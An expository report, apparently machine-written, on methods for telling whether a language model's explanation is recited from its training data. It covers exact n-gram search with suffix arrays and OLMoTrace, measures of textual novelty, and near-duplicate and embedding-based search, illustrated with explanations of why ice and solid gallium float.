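# Detecting whether a language model's explanation appears in its training data

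## What it means for an explanation to be in the training data

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. People often ask these models for explanations, such as why a vaccine works or why one line of a proof follows from the line before. When a model gives a good explanation, it may have put the reasons together itself or reproduced an explanation from the text it learned from. To try to find out which, researchers can search the training text if it is public. If it isn't public, they look for signs in the model's probabilities, or give the model problems that nobody had solved when its training ended.

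### Why the origin of an explanation matters

Suppose someone asks a model why ice floats, and it answers, "Ice floats because hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open lattice, which makes ice less dense than liquid water." The answer is correct, but its value as evidence that the model understands physics depends on where it came from.

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding mathematically and gives a reason to count explanations as evidence of it. Verifying that an agent understands a subject would require asking it every question in that subject, and there are far too many, often infinitely many. An explanation reduces the number of questions needed because it in effect answers many similar ones at once. Someone who says that ice floats because it is less dense than water has also said, more or less, what cork and lead will do in water.

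The shortcut works only if the speaker would apply the same reasons to both the cork and the lead. A speaker who has only memorised the sentence has answered just one question. People rarely worry about memorisation in human experts, since nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of what a language model trains on. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes how listeners assume that an expert who explains why a solution works understands the causes. Language models now routinely produce text with the same coherence, correct terminology and confidence about mechanisms, but those sentences could come from their enormous training data instead of from understanding. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that a prominent argument against treating these systems as human-like is that memorised patterns from the training data explain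 their behaviour better than genuine cognition does.

Long before language models, philosophers encountered this problem in people who repeat what they have heard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) collects the main positions. Alison Hills points out that a person can accept on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the two claims are connected. Such a person can't draw further inferences from the connection. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. This person knows why the sea rises and falls but would still ask how the moon's gravity produces that effect. Elgin, de Regt and Wilkenfeld emphasize the ability to handle new cases. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar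 one and predict how changing one part will affect the rest.

Some philosophers reject this view. Grimm thinks understanding often passes easily from speaker to hearer. If a colleague tells you she is late because of traffic, you understand why she is late. Defenders of the view respond that you already know how traffic holds people up, and that such background has to be in place. Jonathan Kvanvig goes further and argues that understanding can come about by accident. In his example, someone reads a history book full of errors, dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth, and the reader comes away understanding the period. Critics reject the example, but it shows a limit to what any study of training data can settle. A physics teacher who repeats a textbook's sentence about ice word for word may still understand ice perfectly well. Finding the textbook removes one reason to credit her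 with understanding, but other reasons may remain, such as how she handles the next question.

### Tokens, n-grams and the stages of training

Asking whether an explanation was in the training data requires a unit of comparison and a clear idea of what the data include.

Language models process text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or words. The answer about ice has twenty words and therefore sixteen 5-grams, from "Ice floats because hydrogen bonds" to "less dense than liquid water". *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) defines a text as a member of a dataset if the two share at least one n-gram. The result depends on n. If n equals the length of the text, only a complete copy counts. If n is 5, a remark in the dataset that cooking oil is "less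 dense than liquid water" makes the answer about ice a member, even though the remark explains nothing about ice. Developers use different lengths when they check whether test questions leaked into training. Liu and colleagues cite an overlap of 50 characters for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 8 tokens for Meta's Llama 3. In this report, a verbatim match is a stretch of output that occurs token for token in the training corpus.

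The training corpus is all the text that a model learned from, and it comes in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models from the research institute Ai2, lays them out:

- Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text.
- Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens.
- An extension that teaches the model to handle long documents takes another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the size of the model.
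- Post-training then turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions.

The later stages are far smaller than the first, but the developers choose their contents to strengthen mathematics, code and reasoning, among other things. A search of the pretraining text alone would therefore miss the material most likely to contain worked explanations. The report also distinguishes the pools of source text that Ai2 collected (9 trillion tokens for pretraining) from the mixes that the models trained on. A model cannot have gotten its answer from a document that was in the pool but not in the mix.

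How much of a model's training data outsiders can inspect depends on how its developer releases it. An open-data model is one whose full training corpus is public. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) presents a family of such models and contrasts it with "open-weight only" models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, the numbers the model computes with, but don't release the corpus. An API-only model runs on its developer's servers, and outsiders can only send it text and read its replies. OpenAI and Anthropic keep both their models and their data closed, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. Open-data models vary widely in size. The CNA article covers the K2 Horizon family, which the institute IFM released with its training data in September 2026, and whose largest model has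 375 billion parameters, or weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) announces five fully open models of between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, small enough for researchers with modest computing resources.

An open corpus can include text generated by models whose own training data is closed. The blog essay *Open and Shut* notes that Ai2 generated some of Olmo's later mathematical training text with Qwen and took some reasoning examples from GPT-4. A search of the published corpus will find that text, but it cannot show whether Qwen or GPT-4 copied it from somewhere else.

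### Three senses of "appears"

Here are four explanations for comparison. No model produced them; they are illustrations.

- (a) The stock sentence: "Ice floats because hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open lattice, which makes ice less dense than liquid water."
- (b) The rewording: "When water freezes, attraction between neighbouring molecules locks them into a framework full of gaps; a given volume of the solid therefore weighs less than the same volume of the liquid, and it stays at the surface."
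- (c) The German version: "Eis schwimmt, weil Wasserstoffbrücken seine Moleküle in einem offenen Gitter halten, wodurch es eine geringere Dichte hat als flüssiges Wasser."
- (d) The gallium version: "Solid gallium floats on molten gallium because covalent bonds between pairs of atoms hold the crystal in an open structure, which makes the solid less dense than the melt."

A training corpus might contain the stock sentence, tables of densities and descriptions of crystals, but nothing else on floating solids. If a model outputs the stock sentence, its explanation appears in the corpus in the plainest sense, word for word. A program can check for this, and exact search exists for models with open training data.

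The rewording shares no 5-gram with the stock sentence, and the German version shares hardly any words with it, but both give the same reasons in the same order: bonds, gaps, lower density, floating. Both are in the corpus as semantic duplicates of the stock sentence, which means they express the same content in different words. A near-duplicate differs from the original only in small edits or formatting. Deleting "liquid" from the stock sentence would produce one. An argument in prose and the same argument in equations can also be semantic duplicates.

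The gallium version is about a different substance, but its reasoning is correct. Solid gallium has a density of 5.907 grams per cubic centimetre and the liquid at its melting point 6.095, so a lump of the solid floats with about three per cent of its volume above the surface, compared with roughly eight per cent for ice in fresh water. In the crystal, each atom is covalently bonded to one close neighbour and has six others somewhat further away. In the melt, each atom has about ten neighbours and the packing is tighter. The imagined corpus contains the two densities, the crystal structure, and the pattern of argument that leads from bonding to floating, but no text that applies them to explain why solid gallium floats.

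Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) give a clearer example of an explanation's ingredients, from arithmetic, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A model that works out (7 − 4) × 7 step by step may have seen no training document containing that calculation, but many that show how to deal with brackets first and then multiply. They call knowledge of such methods procedural knowledge.

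The gallium version is easy to overinterpret, because a model could produce it by swapping nouns in the similarly worded stock sentence. But the model would also need information that gallium is a suitable noun. Most metals shrink when they freeze, and the same sentence about lead would be false because solid lead sinks in molten lead. Whether the gallium version appears in the training data also depends on the corpus, and real corpora contain more than the imagined one. Encyclopedia articles on gallium give both densities and list water among the few other substances whose liquid is the denser form, so a model may well have been trained on something close to the gallium version.

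### Recited and constructed explanations

Whether an explanation appears in the corpus depends only on the texts being compared, not on how the model produced the explanation. Two other terms describe how the model produced it. An explanation is recited if the model reproduces its content and order of reasoning from a training text, in the same words or different ones. It is constructed if the model put the chain of reasons together itself, wherever it learned the parts.

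Neither definition depends on wording. If a model trained on the stock sentence and translates it into German, the German version is recited, even though every word is new. A constructed explanation may rely entirely on borrowed facts, as nearly every explanation a person constructs does. The order of the steps matters because different lines of reasoning can reach the same conclusion. For example, an answer could also explain why ice floats by starting with water pressure, which is greater on the underside of a block of ice than on its top, and then comparing the resulting upward push with the block's weight. That answer would not be a semantic duplicate of the stock sentence. Long explanations can be mixed, with the first steps recited and the last one constructed, in which case the terms apply to each part separately.

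Other papers make related distinctions. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) separates "reproduction", meaning output whose content already exists in the corpus, from "composition", meaning output that is correct and coherent but unlike any single training document. Both terms describe how closely an output resembles the corpus, so they belong with the senses of "appears". In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a model "recites" when it copies, token for token, a passage that occurs many times in its training data, such as a software licence. That is much narrower than recitation as defined here. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses "principled understanding" for a change inside the network, in which a model stops relying on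 memorised facts and has found a compact circuit, a working part of the network, that connects them. A model with such a circuit for density and floating could construct the gallium version, but it could also sometimes recite the stock sentence.

### From a match to recitation, and from no match to construction

Researchers can search a corpus for a sentence, but they cannot watch a model recite one. Most of the evidence is about texts, so they have to infer how the model produced an explanation. They rely mainly on two inferences: that the model recited the explanation if it appears in the training corpus, and that the model put the reasons together itself if a search finds no match.

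A match does not prove that a model is reciting, because some text is predictable. Prashanth and colleagues point out that a model that has learned a pattern can perfectly reproduce a sequence that was never in its training data, such as a list that counts upwards or a repeated phrase. A short explanation in a well-covered subject is also predictable, though less strictly. The physics fixes the order of the reasons why ice floats, and there are only so many brief ways to state them in English, so a model that had worked out the explanation from bonds and densities might well produce something very like the stock sentence. A search would then report a match that was only a coincidence.

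A word search can miss an explanation that appears in the training data in different words, so finding no match doesn't show that the model constructed the explanation itself. For example, a model could train on a stock English sentence and give the same reasons in German. Searching its English corpus for the words of the answer would find nothing, even though every reason came from that sentence.

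## Searching open training data for the exact words

When a model's training text is public, the most direct check on an explanation is to look for its wording there, but scanning that much text can be slow. The training data of OLMo 2, one of Ai2's families of open-data models, comes to about 4.6 trillion tokens, so a program reading a million tokens a second would need 53 days to scan it for one phrase. Search tools avoid the full scan by sorting the corpus in advance.

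### How a suffix array finds a phrase

In *Infini-gram* (2024), Liu, Min and colleagues present the search engine behind most of the work in this section. It relies on a suffix array, which is easiest to see on a very small corpus. Take the six words "ice floats because ice is light". A suffix is everything from some word to the end, so this corpus has six of them. In alphabetical order they are:

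| Place in the list | Suffix | Starts at word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | because ice is light | 3 |
| 2 | floats because ice is light | 2 |
| 3 | ice floats because ice is light | 1 |
| 4 | ice is light | 4 |
| 5 | is light | 5 |
| 6 | light | 6 |

The suffix array is the right-hand column: 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, 6. The program doesn't need to store the suffixes, because each number gives the position in the text where it can start reading one.

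Sorting puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other. "Ice" occurs twice in the corpus, and the two suffixes that begin with it are at places 3 and 4. To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it and uses their places in the list to calculate how many there are. It finds each one by checking the middle of the list, seeing which half the entry is in, and repeating the process on that half. Searching a trillion entries this way takes about 40 halvings, because 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. Each entry also gives the phrase's position in the corpus, so the program can fetch the document that contains it.

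Infini-gram does the same with tokens, sorted by ID number. Each token in the corpus takes up seven bytes, two for the token and five for its pointer in the array. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, Liu, Min and colleagues built the index on one machine in about two days, and it filled 10 terabytes of disk. Counting a phrase takes about 20 milliseconds, whether it has five tokens or a thousand. The older method stored a table of every n-gram with its count. For 5-grams alone, that table would take 28 terabytes, and it couldn't be used to count longer phrases.

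### From an answer to its documents

A phrase must be chosen before it can be counted, and a 458-token answer contains about 105,000 different runs of tokens. OLMoTrace, a tool from Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), chooses phrases automatically. It takes a finished answer from one of Ai2's models and displays training documents that share its wording. The search begins only after the model has finished writing, so the model does not read these documents while it answers, as some chatbots do with the web pages they cite.

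The tool first finds every maximal matching span, which is a stretch of the answer that appears token for token in the training data and isn't part of a longer matching stretch. A span can't start or end mid-word, and it can contain a full stop or line break only at its end.

To find these spans, the program needs the longest match from each starting position in the answer. Suppose the answer is "ice floats well" and the corpus is the six words above. OLMoTrace looks up the whole phrase once, using what infini-gram calls a FIND query, instead of looking up "ice", then "ice floats", then "ice floats well" until the count reaches zero. The phrase isn't in the corpus, but the halving still ends where the phrase would be, between "ice floats because ice is light" and "ice is light". Because the list is sorted, no entry can share a longer opening with the phrase than the closer of these two neighbours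 does. The program compares the phrase with both and finds two words in common with the first and one with the second, so the longest match is "ice floats". The next starting position gives "floats", which the program discards because it lies inside the longer span.

On the real corpus, which Ai2 splits into 12 parts, each token of the answer requires about 960 disk reads, because the search takes 40 halvings in each part and two reads per halving. Disks that handle 80,000 reads a second can process a 100-token answer in 1.2 seconds.

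Many of the spans are stock phrases, so the second step keeps only the most distinctive. For each span, the program multiplies the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. This product, the span unigram probability, is small when a span is long or contains rare words. The program keeps the spans with the smallest products, up to a number equal to 5 per cent of the answer's length in tokens, or 23 spans for an answer of 458 tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans, but those led to less relevant documents.

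Next the program retrieves up to ten documents for each span, choosing ten at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans, and merges extracts from the same document. Finally it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores each document by the words it shares with the user's question and the model's answer combined, giving more weight to rare words.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues timed search and retrieval on 98 conversations, against all 3.2 billion documents that OLMo 2 32B Instruct trained on. The process took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer, for answers averaging 458 tokens. An expert graded the retrieved documents from 0, for a different topic, to 3, for an exact match with what the user wanted to know. The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five 1.43. GPT-4o graded the same results a little lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, and its grades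 correlated with the expert's at 0.73. The team then tuned the tool using GPT-4o's grades, which raised those averages to 1.82 and 1.50. At those settings, about 63 per cent of top documents scored 2 or 3. The grades measure whether a document is on the right topic, which is much weaker than showing that the model learned its answer there.

### Two explanations of ice

The stock sentence about ice, version (a) in the previous section, is the easy case. Suppose it appears on a few school-science pages in the corpus and a model gives it as its answer. The lookup that starts at "Ice" matches all the way to the full stop. Lookups from later words end at the same full stop, so their spans lie inside the first one and are discarded. OLMoTrace can keep two spans from an answer of this length, but here one covers the whole answer. It displays the science pages, and BM25 ranks them high because they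 contain every word of the answer.

Version (b), the rewording about a framework full of gaps, shares no two consecutive words with the stock sentence. The tool may keep three spans, probably phrases like "than the same volume of the", which occur in documents on many subjects. The science pages can appear in the results only if they contain one of those phrases elsewhere. BM25 can't add them, because it ranks only the documents already retrieved by matching the spans.

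Someone who suspects a rewording can improve the search somewhat by trying other phrases. Infini-gram's public search service lets them combine phrases with AND and OR, and by default it finds places where the phrases occur within 100 tokens of each other, according to its documentation, *API Endpoint*. For example, a search for "gaps" or "open lattice" near "less dense" or "same volume" would find the stock sentence. But the person has to think of the other wording themselves. Embedding search, covered in the next section, compares meanings instead.

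OLMoTrace also cannot match an explanation longer than a sentence as a single span, because no span can cross a full stop. If a model copies five consecutive sentences from a textbook, OLMoTrace can display them only as separate spans that lead to the same document. A user can click on the document to highlight every span it contains, but has to read it to check whether the sentences appear in the same order. Derivations set out line by line are split up in the same way.

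The search may also miss sentences that connect the steps of an argument, because the filter favours rare words and these sentences often consist of common ones, such as "so it must weigh less than what it pushes aside". Choosing ten documents at random can also make it harder to see that two sentences have a common source. If a passage occurs in 100 documents and the program independently draws ten of them for each of two sentences, there is about a one in three chance that the two draws share no document.

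### Which corpora are open to search

OLMoTrace searches the whole training data of the models it supports, from pretraining to post-training. Infini-gram's public service lets anyone search for a phrase of their own choosing, and as of June 2026 its main indexes were these:

| Corpus | Tokens | Connection to models |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 4.61 trillion | all stages of training |
| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | 4.61 trillion | all stages of training |
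| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 4.61 trillion | all stages of training |
| OLMo-mix-1124 | 4.58 trillion | pretraining of OLMo 2 |
| DCLM-baseline | 4.34 trillion | a filtered web corpus |
| Dolma 1.7 | 2.60 trillion | an earlier OLMo model |
| RedPajama | 1.39 trillion | a public imitation of the data for Meta's first LLaMA |
| The Pile, training part | 383 billion | Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J |
| C4, training part | 198 billion | a filtered web corpus |

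The service's list had no index for Olmo 3, although Ai2 publishes the data. An index of its 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text would take up about 41 terabytes, at seven bytes a token. The list also had no index for Marin or Apertus, which *Olmo 3* names as other fully open models, though outsiders could index their data too.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, 2025) describes a service that covers more of the web, using a compressed relative of the suffix array to search at internet scale. Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* gives a sample search, taking about half a second, of a 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, which collects and publishes web pages. Developers filter such crawls before training on them, so a match shows only that a text was on the web and might have been in a model's training data. Xu found that up to 74.2 per cent of GSM8K, a widely used test of school mathematics, was contaminated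 in crawls like these.

OLMoTrace, on Ai2's demonstration website, can search Olmo 3's training data. The *Olmo 3* report presents this openness as a way to trace chains of reasoning back to their original training data. When the model came out, the programmer Simon Willison asked the 32-billion-parameter version for a short biography of himself, and the result included the false claim that he worked at Anthropic (Willison, 2025, *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*). OLMoTrace matched phrases like "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to documents about other people, and none of the documents he saw had anything to do with him. One test by one user doesn't measure how often this happens, but exact matching can be expected to return unrelated documents when text is built from stock phrases.

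### What a match is worth

Liu, Blanton and colleagues caution against treating the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the model's answer or as evidence that the answer is true. They do assume that documents sharing the answer's wording are more likely than others to have influenced it. Testing whether a particular document did so requires removing it and retraining the model, which a later section covers.

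One of their own examples shows why the caution matters. OLMo correctly solved Problem 4 of the 2024 AIME I, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. OLMoTrace found a line of its calculation word for word in the post-training data:

$$\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!} = 210$$

This is the number of ways to choose four things out of ten, so it can appear in any problem that involves such a choice. In the competition problem, a player picks four numbers from one to ten and a lottery draws four. She wins a prize if at least two of her numbers are drawn and the grand prize if all four are. The task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won something. Of the 210 possible draws, 90 match exactly two of her numbers, 24 match three and one matches all four, so the probability is 1 in 115. The 210 cancels out, so a solver doesn't need the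 line that matched. The hard part is seeing that one should count the 115 winning draws and compare the one grand-prize draw with them, and the match provides no evidence about where the model got that idea.

A match can also lead to a document that repeats something famous. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace traced "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The line is well known from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so it probably appears in many training documents.

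Short matches are to be expected even when nobody has copied anything. Infini-gram's documentation reports that "University of Washington", which is three tokens long, occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, or about once every 590,000 tokens. At the same rate, a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens would contain it about 7.8 million times. Suppose that a sentence begins with a phrase this common, and that at each later point another writer would choose the same next token one time in ten. The expected number of matches then falls quickly with length:

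| Length of phrase | Expected occurrences in 4.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 7.8 million |
| 8 tokens | 78 |
| 10 tokens | 0.8 |
| 13 tokens | 0.0008 |

So an eight-token match is hardly evidence of copying, but a 13-token match would be, if the one-in-ten assumption held. Much of ordinary language is easier to predict than that. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, derive a more cautious limit. They assume that nine in ten tokens are uncertain, and that even the likeliest choice for each of those has a probability of at most q. A corpus of N tokens contains at most N different n-grams, so

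$$P(\text{an } n\text{-gram matches by chance}) \le N \cdot q^{0.9n}$$

They take q to be about 0.29, based on the best predictions models had achieved on the Pile, which contains 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokenizer. The right-hand side drops below 1 at 24 tokens and below 0.001 at 30. For a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens, it drops below 1 at 26.

Even this cautious rule is likely to fail for explanations, because the subject dictates so much of the wording. "Bonds", for example, is almost certain to follow "hydrogen" in a sentence about ice. A long match is therefore stronger evidence of copying in a story, where the writer has more choice of words, than in a standard explanation of the same length.

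Human writing provides a practical baseline because it also matches the corpus for several tokens at a time. Liu, Min and colleagues compared passages written by people with the Pile, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with those passages. At a typical point in a passage, the preceding six tokens appeared as an exact sequence somewhere in the corpus. Merrill and colleagues found a mean match of 4.7 tokens for Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete, although the longest match was 66 tokens. The two studies used different texts and slightly different measures.

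### Reading an exact count

Infini-gram gives an exact count of the string a user enters, but that count often doesn't quite answer the user's question. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) used such counts to study how often particular sentences appeared in models' training data, and identified three properties of the counts that matter to anyone relying on them.

The count is the minimum number of times the sentence appeared in the model's training data. The search misses copies with a curly quotation mark, a different comma or a line break in another place, because these change the sequence of tokens. For example, it doesn't count a copy of the stock sentence about ice that has a dash instead of the comma. The index may also be incomplete. Nik Khah searched OLMo-mix-1124, which leaves out the smaller mix of text that OLMo 2 trained on at the end of pretraining.

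A search can return zero matches because the index is offline or the query is badly formed, so a zero should be checked by also searching for a phrase known to be in the data. Nik Khah began every batch of searches with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and saved no results if that search returned zero. Searches that combine phrases with AND can also return a false zero. When a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram examines only a sample of the documents that contain it, and according to its documentation, two common words can then appear never to occur together.

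The length of the search phrase also affects the count. Nik Khah took twelve passages from six novels that appear many times in the corpus, and extended each search from 6 words to 40. For most passages the count stayed steady, because the corpus contained whole copies of the book. For a few it fell to a tenth or less somewhere past 25 words, where the copies began to differ in formatting, and for one it reached zero within ten words. A 140-word paragraph typically returned zero, even though the corpus contained the book. Searching for a model's whole explanation would probably return zero too, whether or not the model had copied it. Nik Khah settled on sentences of 10 to 16 words, which were long enough to identify one book but short enough to match despite small differences between copies.

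Nik Khah also found that a sentence's count in one corpus does little to predict its count in another. A typical sentence from the middle of *Moby-Dick* occurred about 100 times in OLMo-mix and 10 times in the Pile, while a typical sentence from the Sherlock Holmes stories occurred 5 times in OLMo-mix and 14 times in the Pile. Across 747 sentences, the rank correlation between the two corpora was only 0.15, where 1 would mean that the sentences ranked in the same order in both. Searching the Pile is therefore a poor way to estimate how often a sentence appeared in OLMo 2's training data, and presumably a worse one for a model whose training data isn't public. A later section covers how he used the counts to test whether models predict a sentence more easily the more often it appears in their training data.

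Even a slightly edited sentence needs its own search. For one test, Nik Khah changed a word in each of twelve famous lines, intending to make sentences that no model could have seen. Two of the twelve were already in the corpus because other people had written the same variants.

### How much of a model's wording is new

Researchers have also measured how much of a model's text in general is new. Merrill and colleagues use n-novelty, a measure from McCoy and colleagues (2021), which is the share of a text's n-grams that don't occur in the training corpus. In their example, which uses letters, the corpus is "hello world" and the text is "lloyd". One of the text's five letters is new, the "y". Two of its four pairs are new, "oy" and "yd", and so are two of its three triples. Novelty rises with n for any text, so a model's score is meaningful only when compared with the score for human writing.

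According to Merrill and colleagues, McCoy's team studied small models trained on up to 40 gigabytes of text. The models' short n-grams were new less often than those in human text (2 to 3 per cent of token pairs, compared with 6 per cent), but their longer n-grams were new more often. Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with the Pythia models and the Pile, which is about thirty times larger. For this they built an index called Rusty-DAWG. Its search time doesn't grow with the corpus, but it needs about four times as much storage as a suffix array. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, wrote 500 texts of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt.

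This time the pattern was reversed: the model's text had a larger share of new short runs than human text and a smaller share of new long ones. Of Pythia's token pairs, 8 per cent were absent from its training data, compared with 5 per cent of those in human text from after the Pile's cutoff. For runs of ten tokens, the figures were 93 per cent for Pythia and 98 per cent for the human text. Many of the long copied runs were software licences and standard lines of code.

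The result depended heavily on which human text the model's output was compared with. Merrill and colleagues had first compared Pythia with the Pile's validation set, which the Pile's makers had held back from training. A quarter of those documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training part, so Pythia looked original by comparison. A setting that made the model favour likelier tokens reduced the share of new 10-grams from 93 to 71 per cent. Larger models also matched the corpus for longer stretches. These models are several years old and were not trained as assistants, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

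*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that counts words instead of n-grams. It is the share of a text's words that lie outside every run of at least L words also found in the corpus. Suppose a corpus contains only "less dense than liquid water" from the twenty-word stock sentence about ice. For L = 5, those five words are covered, so the share is 75 per cent. For L = 6, no words are covered, so the share is 100 per cent. The paper adds up the shares for different values of L to get its Creativity Index.

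When infini-gram finds no exact match, their program searches the most similar documents for a phrase whose words are close in meaning. It uses Word Mover's Distance, which places related words near each other on a map and measures how far the words of one phrase would have to move to become the words of the other. "Open lattice" and "open framework" would be a short distance apart. The rewording of the ice explanation also changes the order and grammar, so this matching might catch parts of it but could easily miss the whole.

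Lu and colleagues compared professional authors and famous speakers with models including ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat. With exact matching, the human index was on average 66.2 per cent higher than the models' across novels, poems and speeches. For novels alone, the gap was 52.2 per cent, rising to 102.5 per cent when the search also accepted approximate matches. Some of the models' wording that had no exact match was therefore close to existing text. The comparison doesn't apply directly to explanations, because Hemingway tried to sound different from other writers, and the author of a chemistry textbook has no reason to. The study also searched RedPajama rather than each model's actual training data.

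New wording isn't necessarily good either. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read passages closely, half from *New Yorker* fiction and half by OLMo models. A smaller follow-up added GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The writers made 8,618 judgments of whether an expression made sense, fitted its context and seemed original, and the researchers counted it as creative if it did all three. They compared these judgments with how rare the wording was in OLMo's training data. Expressions with rarer wording were more likely to count as creative, but in about 91 per cent of the judgments on the rarest quarter, the expression did not.

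That figure is weaker evidence against n-gram novelty than it seems. The writers judged only about 7 per cent of all the expressions creative, so most of any group would not have qualified. One expression with rare wording that did not qualify was GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Stronger evidence is that about a quarter of the creative expressions had wording more common than average, including "Even when you're here, you're not here".

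In the OLMo passages, expressions with rarer wording were also less likely to fit their context, while in the human passages rarity made no difference. If the same holds for explanations, a run of words that occurs nowhere in the training data may sometimes be a mistake. For example, the false claim "solid lead floats on molten lead" is probably much rarer in a corpus than the true claim that ice floats on water.

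## Finding the same explanation in different words

Exact search can find the stock sentence about ice, but not the rewording (b) or the German version (c). Finding those requires a looser comparison than matching exact sequences of tokens. Counting shared phrases takes little enough computation to do for billions of documents. Asking a language model to compare two passages is much more reliable, but takes too much computation for more than a small selection. Most searches therefore use a method that needs little computation to pick candidates and a more demanding one to check them.

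### Counting shared phrases

A program can break each text into overlapping runs of, say, three words and count how many runs two texts have in common, wherever they occur. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs they contain between them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The stock sentence has 18 three-word runs. Deleting "liquid" leaves 17, and 16 of those also occur in the original. Together the two versions contain 19 distinct runs, so their similarity is 16/19, or 0.84.

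A billion documents form about 500 million billion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. MinHash replaces each text with a short signature. A hash function turns every run of words into a number that is effectively random, but always the same for the same run. MinHash keeps only the smallest number from each text. If we pool the runs of two texts, each run is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two texts have the same minimum only if the run with the smallest number occurs in both. The chance that their minimums match therefore equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each text a signature of 100 numbers.

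Locality-sensitive hashing then finds similar signatures without comparing every pair. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers, and puts texts in the same group if they have identical numbers in a band. It compares two texts in full only if they share a group for at least one band. All r numbers in a band match with probability J^r, so the chance of catching a pair is

$$P = 1 - (1 - J^r)^b$$

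With 20 bands of five numbers, the program catches 99.96 per cent of pairs with a similarity of 0.8, because the chance that a given band matches is 0.8^5, or 0.328, and the chance that all 20 fail to match is 0.672^20, or 0.0004. It catches 47 per cent of pairs at 0.5 and 4.7 per cent at 0.3. This sharp drop is useful for removing near-duplicates from a corpus, but it means the program misses most rewordings. The table compares other versions of the ice explanation with the stock sentence, using runs of three words and then single words.

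| Version | J, three-word runs | Chance of catching it | J, single words | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence without "liquid" | 0.84 | over 99.9% | 0.95 | over 99.9% |
| (b) Rewording | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.04% |
| (c) German | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | under 0.001% |
| (d) Gallium | 0.05 | under 0.001% | 0.38 | 14% |

Switching to single words makes the search looser but not more accurate. The program is far more likely to flag the gallium version, which explains something else, than the rewording that gives the same explanation. The gallium version scores higher because it keeps the sentence's structure ("floats", "because", "which makes", "less dense than").

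Similarity is also low when a document is much longer than the explanation. If a 1,000-word web page quotes the stock sentence exactly, the page and the sentence share 18 runs out of about 998, so their similarity is 0.02. A search for short explanations therefore has to cut documents into short pieces, or measure the share of the explanation's runs that the document contains.

### Comparing meanings

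An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector. Its training adjusts the vectors so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, and the cosine for vectors at right angles is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. To search a corpus, a program cuts it into passages, computes a vector for each passage and stores the vectors in an index. It then computes a vector for the model's answer and retrieves the passages whose vectors have the highest cosine with it.

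Embedding search would probably place the rewording close to the stock sentence, because both are about the structure and density of frozen water. It could also find the German version if the embedding model was trained on text in both languages. But the gallium version would probably score fairly high too.

A single vector has to summarise a whole passage, so many systems use a second program, a reranker, to look at the best candidates in more detail. One reranker, ColBERTv2, keeps a vector for every token. For each token in the answer it finds the most similar token in the candidate passage, and it adds up these best matches:

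$$S(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j \; q_i \cdot d_j$$

In the rewording, "gaps" might match "open", and "weighs" might match "dense". This makes the comparison finer, but the sum doesn't directly measure the order of the reasons, so a passage that mentioned all the same things but got the causes backwards could still score well.

The last step is to have a language model judge whether the two passages match. The judge can recognise the argument from bonds to gaps to lower density both in the rewording and in German. Its verdict on the gallium version would depend on its instructions. It should answer no if they specify the same explanation of the same fact, but it could reasonably answer yes if they specify that one text supplies the main idea of the other.

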